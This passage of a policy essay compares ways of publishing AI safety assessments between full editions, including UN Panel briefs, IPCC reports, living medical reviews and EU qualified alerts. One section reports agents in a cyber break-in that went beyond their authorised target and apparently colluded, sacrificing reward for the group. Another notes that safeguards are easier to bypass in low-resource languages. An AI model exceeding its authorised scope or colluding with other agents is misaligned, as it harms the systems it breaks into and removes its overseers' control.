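The second brief, from November, covers how countries can build AI capacity. It finds that a country can benefit from AI without developing its own frontier models, and that applications designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. UNIN's summary also mentions that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A health minister in Addis Ababa could use the brief to argue for tests written with native speakers.

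Little of this would have gone out of date by May. Countries build expertise and institutions over years, and the performance gap between languages is one of the more lasting findings about AI. Only one of the two briefs so far has needed to come out quickly, though this one may still have been worth publishing separately, because an official who wants advice on capacity can read it without searching a report that covers seven domains.

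Morse and colleagues had suggested a more formal way to publish early, in which two-thirds of a working group could approve a report and release it at once as a preliminary draft. The final version would follow after the group had consulted the main expert committee. Readers would know how much checking each version had received, so a minister could use the draft to ask a company questions and wait for the final version before proposing a law.

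### Did speed distort the first brief?

Two weeks after the brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published a strong critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object to the choice of case and to its framing as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the incident was a familiar corporate failure of secure design and oversight, and existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They argue that focusing on the model's behaviour draws attention away from the people who built it and gave it access.

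Tucker and colleagues also criticise how the Panel interprets text that the agents wrote. The brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. They argue that such text only reflects which output is plausible given the training data and the context, so it isn't evidence of a motive. The Panel notes that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think it then fails to apply this caveat.

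The complaint about language is partly fair, because a regulator who reads about agents making sacrifices for each other may imagine something closer to a conspiracy than the evidence supports. The claim that the system "didn't fail at all" is harder to accept. In the test OpenAI built after the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond the authorised target and GPT-6 Astra never did, so the model must be part of the explanation. The break-in could have been prevented either by better containment or by agents that respected the limits of their task.

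The Panel also addressed the company's mistakes. In its press release it calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and in the brief it discusses civil liability and the difficulties of applying it to AI. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Reviewers from law would probably have asked for a fuller treatment of liability, so wider review might have led to one, but it wouldn't have made the two sides agree.

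A less obvious problem is that the two bodies define loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applies the term when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report sets a much higher bar, requiring control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain. An official who read the Safety Report's February edition and then the Panel's September brief could easily think the danger had grown more than it had, because part of the change is in the definition. The two bodies could agree on one definition or at least print both.

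Doubts about a brief also matter more if readers already doubt the body that issued it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026) that the Panel had not resolved how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Readers have to rely more on the writers' reputation when a text has had less review. The Panel could help by publishing, with each brief, the names of its drafters and commenters and the interests they declared.

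### What climate science does between its big reports

The IPCC produces special reports faster than its full assessments by narrowing the subject while keeping the full review. Governments requested the report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and approved it in October 2018, 34 months later. Ninety-one authors and review editors from 40 countries worked on it and answered about 42,000 review comments before governments approved the summary line by line.

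That is fast compared with the IPCC's usual five to seven years, and the report helped change British law. But the same pace would be far too slow for AI capabilities. In 34 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about five to eight times, and the governments' original question might no longer make sense. Special reports also add work for the scientists and officials who review the main reports. The IPCC produced three special reports in its last cycle and plans one, on cities, for the current cycle.

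The other publication, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022* (2023) by Forster, Smith and colleagues, comes from outside the IPCC. It began a yearly update of key figures from the latest IPCC assessment, such as greenhouse gas emissions and human-caused warming. Many of the scientists had worked on IPCC reports, and they follow the IPCC's methods as closely as they can. A scientific journal reviews each edition in public, and governments have no part in approving it.

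The carbon budget shows why this is useful. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that from the start of 2020, people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Over the next five years they emitted roughly 200 billion tonnes. A reader of the 2021 report could have expected about 300 billion to remain at the start of 2025, but the figure in the indicators published that June was 130 billion. The additional drop came from newer data and improved estimates, which no reader could have worked out from the old report.

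Indicators of Global Climate Change relies on the IPCC's authority by keeping as close as possible to its methods. The IPCC settled what to measure and how over years of review, so Forster and colleagues mostly have to defend the new numbers. They publish about six months after the end of the year they cover, with several dozen authors rather than hundreds.

An AI version could work the same way. In each full edition, the Safety Report's writers and reviewers would choose perhaps a dozen measures, along with the tester and method for each. A small team would update the measures every four months. The list could include the 50% and 80% time horizons, results on the hardest British cyber ranges, and the gap between downloadable and closed models. Most of these numbers already exist, so the team would mainly check them and explain breaks in the series.

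Such breaks would be common because AI tests, unlike thermometers, become obsolete as models improve. METR's original tasks, for example, had become too easy for the best models by May 2026. The update team would need permission to replace a measure without waiting for the next edition. It should also be able to print "no reliable measurement" where a number would mislead. In June 2026, a minister would have learned something important from that entry, namely that the most capable models could not be measured reliably.

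### Living reviews in medicine

Medical researchers have gone further and tried to replace editions with continual updates. In a living systematic review, researchers update their review of the evidence as new studies appear, often after monthly searches. *Living systematic review: 1. Introduction* (Elliott, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) recommends the format only if the question matters to decisions, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and new studies are likely to appear.

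The topic of cyberattacks by AI agents would easily pass this test. The definition of a systemic risk would fail because new studies rarely change it, even though it matters to decisions. This is a good reason not to turn the whole Safety Report into a living document. The writers could keep a few chapters current and leave the rest for the full edition.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that a living review can keep up with a fast-moving field. The first version of *Drug treatments for covid-19* (Siemieniuk, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 trials in July 2020, and by April 2021 the review included 196. Doctors still relying on the first version by then would have missed most of the evidence on drugs they were giving to patients.

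Keeping a living review up to date takes a lot of work. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews of medical interventions* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that 195 ordinary registered reviews took an average of 67 weeks and five authors each. A living review spreads some of this effort out, but the work never ends, because somebody has to read the new studies every month, including the many months in which nothing changes. Australia's national COVID-19 evidence taskforce, which at first updated its treatment guidelines every week, stopped in 2023 after its funding ended.

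A living review that is no longer updated can mislead readers more than an old edition. Readers know that a report from February 2026 describes the world at that time, but may assume that a page with no obvious date is current. Every living chapter should therefore show the date of its last search and a date after which readers should stop relying on it.

Frequent updates can also present random variation as a real change. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If they test the growing data five times and stop at the first positive result, that risk rises to about 14%. In medical trials, statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. AI evaluators have no standard correction, and their measurements are often rough, as METR's wide intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show. A living chapter that reported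 every new record as a trend would often need to be corrected.

### Updates when something happens

The European Union's AI Act offers a legal model for reporting only when there is a reason to. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company that provides the model.

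The Commission decides how to respond to an alert. It may demand documents or evaluate the model, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. But the alert goes directly to an authority that can fine a company, whereas the UN Panel's brief went to 193 governments and contained no instructions for any of them. The alert has narrower backing, however, because one group of experts appointed by the Commission writes it and no other government reviews it.

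No qualified alert seems to have become public by early December 2026. The panel could have sent one in confidence, because Article 90 doesn't require publication. The summer's break-ins would have been an obvious occasion for an alert, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and the Commission could question both companies without one. An alert would be more valuable for a danger that a company hadn't noticed or had kept quiet about, though it is uncertain whether the panel would find out about such a danger.

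An international report could adopt a similar rule. Its reviewers could agree in advance that certain events, such as a model doing something the last edition said AI could not do, would lead to a short notice. Bengio's note on o3 in the first edition was an improvised notice of this kind. A rule would make it harder to accuse the chair of picking events that suited an argument, which was Tucker and colleagues' first complaint about the UN brief.

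If the team had to publish a notice each time the length of task that AI can complete doubled, it would publish about two or three a year. With the medical threshold of a 50% change, it would publish three to five. A regular table of figures is better suited to steady trends like this. Triggered notices make more sense for incidents and for sudden failures of an earlier finding, because nobody can schedule those.

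### Tired reviewers, busy readers and hasty mistakes

Every extra publication draws on the same few people. In the 111 days from 15 October 2025 to 3 February 2026, the Safety Report's two lead writers put out two Key Updates and a full edition. Most of the senior advisers had to read all three. Morse and colleagues point out in their proposal for the UN that members of an expert panel also have other jobs. Nobody has published evidence that the reviewers became less careful, though the secretariat could check by comparing the number of comments per page it received on each text. If tiredness helps explain why no third update appeared, a smaller and more regular product would have been the better plan from the start.

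Rotating the reviewers would reduce each reviewer's work. Each country's nominee might comment on one update a year, while a few specialists read every update. This would weaken the claim that 30 countries had reviewed each text, but that claim already means less if some nominees had no time to read it.

Readers' attention is limited too. A yearly report gets a launch, a press conference and sometimes a summit, while five shorter reports might each get less attention. Good timing may make up for this. The first UN brief, for example, covered an event already in the news and came out two days before the Security Council discussed AI. A new edition of a general report might have had more trouble getting noticed then.

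The press release for that brief announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but the brief itself doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one could happen. Ministers will learn to ignore these briefs if every one comes with a sentence like that to attract attention.

Haste has already produced small mistakes. In the second Key Update, a caption dates the models in a chart to between April 2024 and July 2025, but the chart includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The UN press release repeats a sentence within a single quotation. Neither mistake changes a finding. A wrong figure about a named company's model would be far more serious, because the company could use it to discredit the rest of the report, as the IPCC's opponents did with its error about Himalayan glaciers. Years of slow review failed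 to catch that error, so a prompt and visible correction may protect a report's authority better than another month of checking.

Given these trade-offs, each format should be used for a different job. The full edition should keep the broad review, since its categories and definitions last for years and end up in laws. A short table of figures could come out every four months, using methods already settled in the full edition, and briefs could come out only when events need explaining. Governments would still have to pay for the work in quiet years, which is where Australia's living guidelines failed.

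| Design | Delay | Breadth of review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Update | About ten weeks for the first update's time-horizon figure | 23 senior advisers and nominees of 30 countries | 13 to 18 writers, plus most of the full edition's reviewers |
| UN thematic brief | About two months after the incident, for the first | The UN Panel; editing continues after release | Time of up to 40 experts with other jobs |
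| Working-group report (Morse and colleagues) | Half-yearly, or sooner for urgent subjects | Two-thirds of a working group, then the expert committee | Four permanent working groups |
| IPCC special report | 34 months from request to approval, for 1.5°C | Experts and all member governments | 91 authors and review editors, plus an approval session |
| Indicators of Global Climate Change | About six months after the year they cover | Journal reviewers, in public | Several dozen scientists every year |
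| Living review | Weeks to months | Usually journal reviewers | Staff and funding for as long as it stays current |
| EU qualified alert | No fixed schedule | The EU's scientific panel only | Small for each alert, but needs a standing panel |
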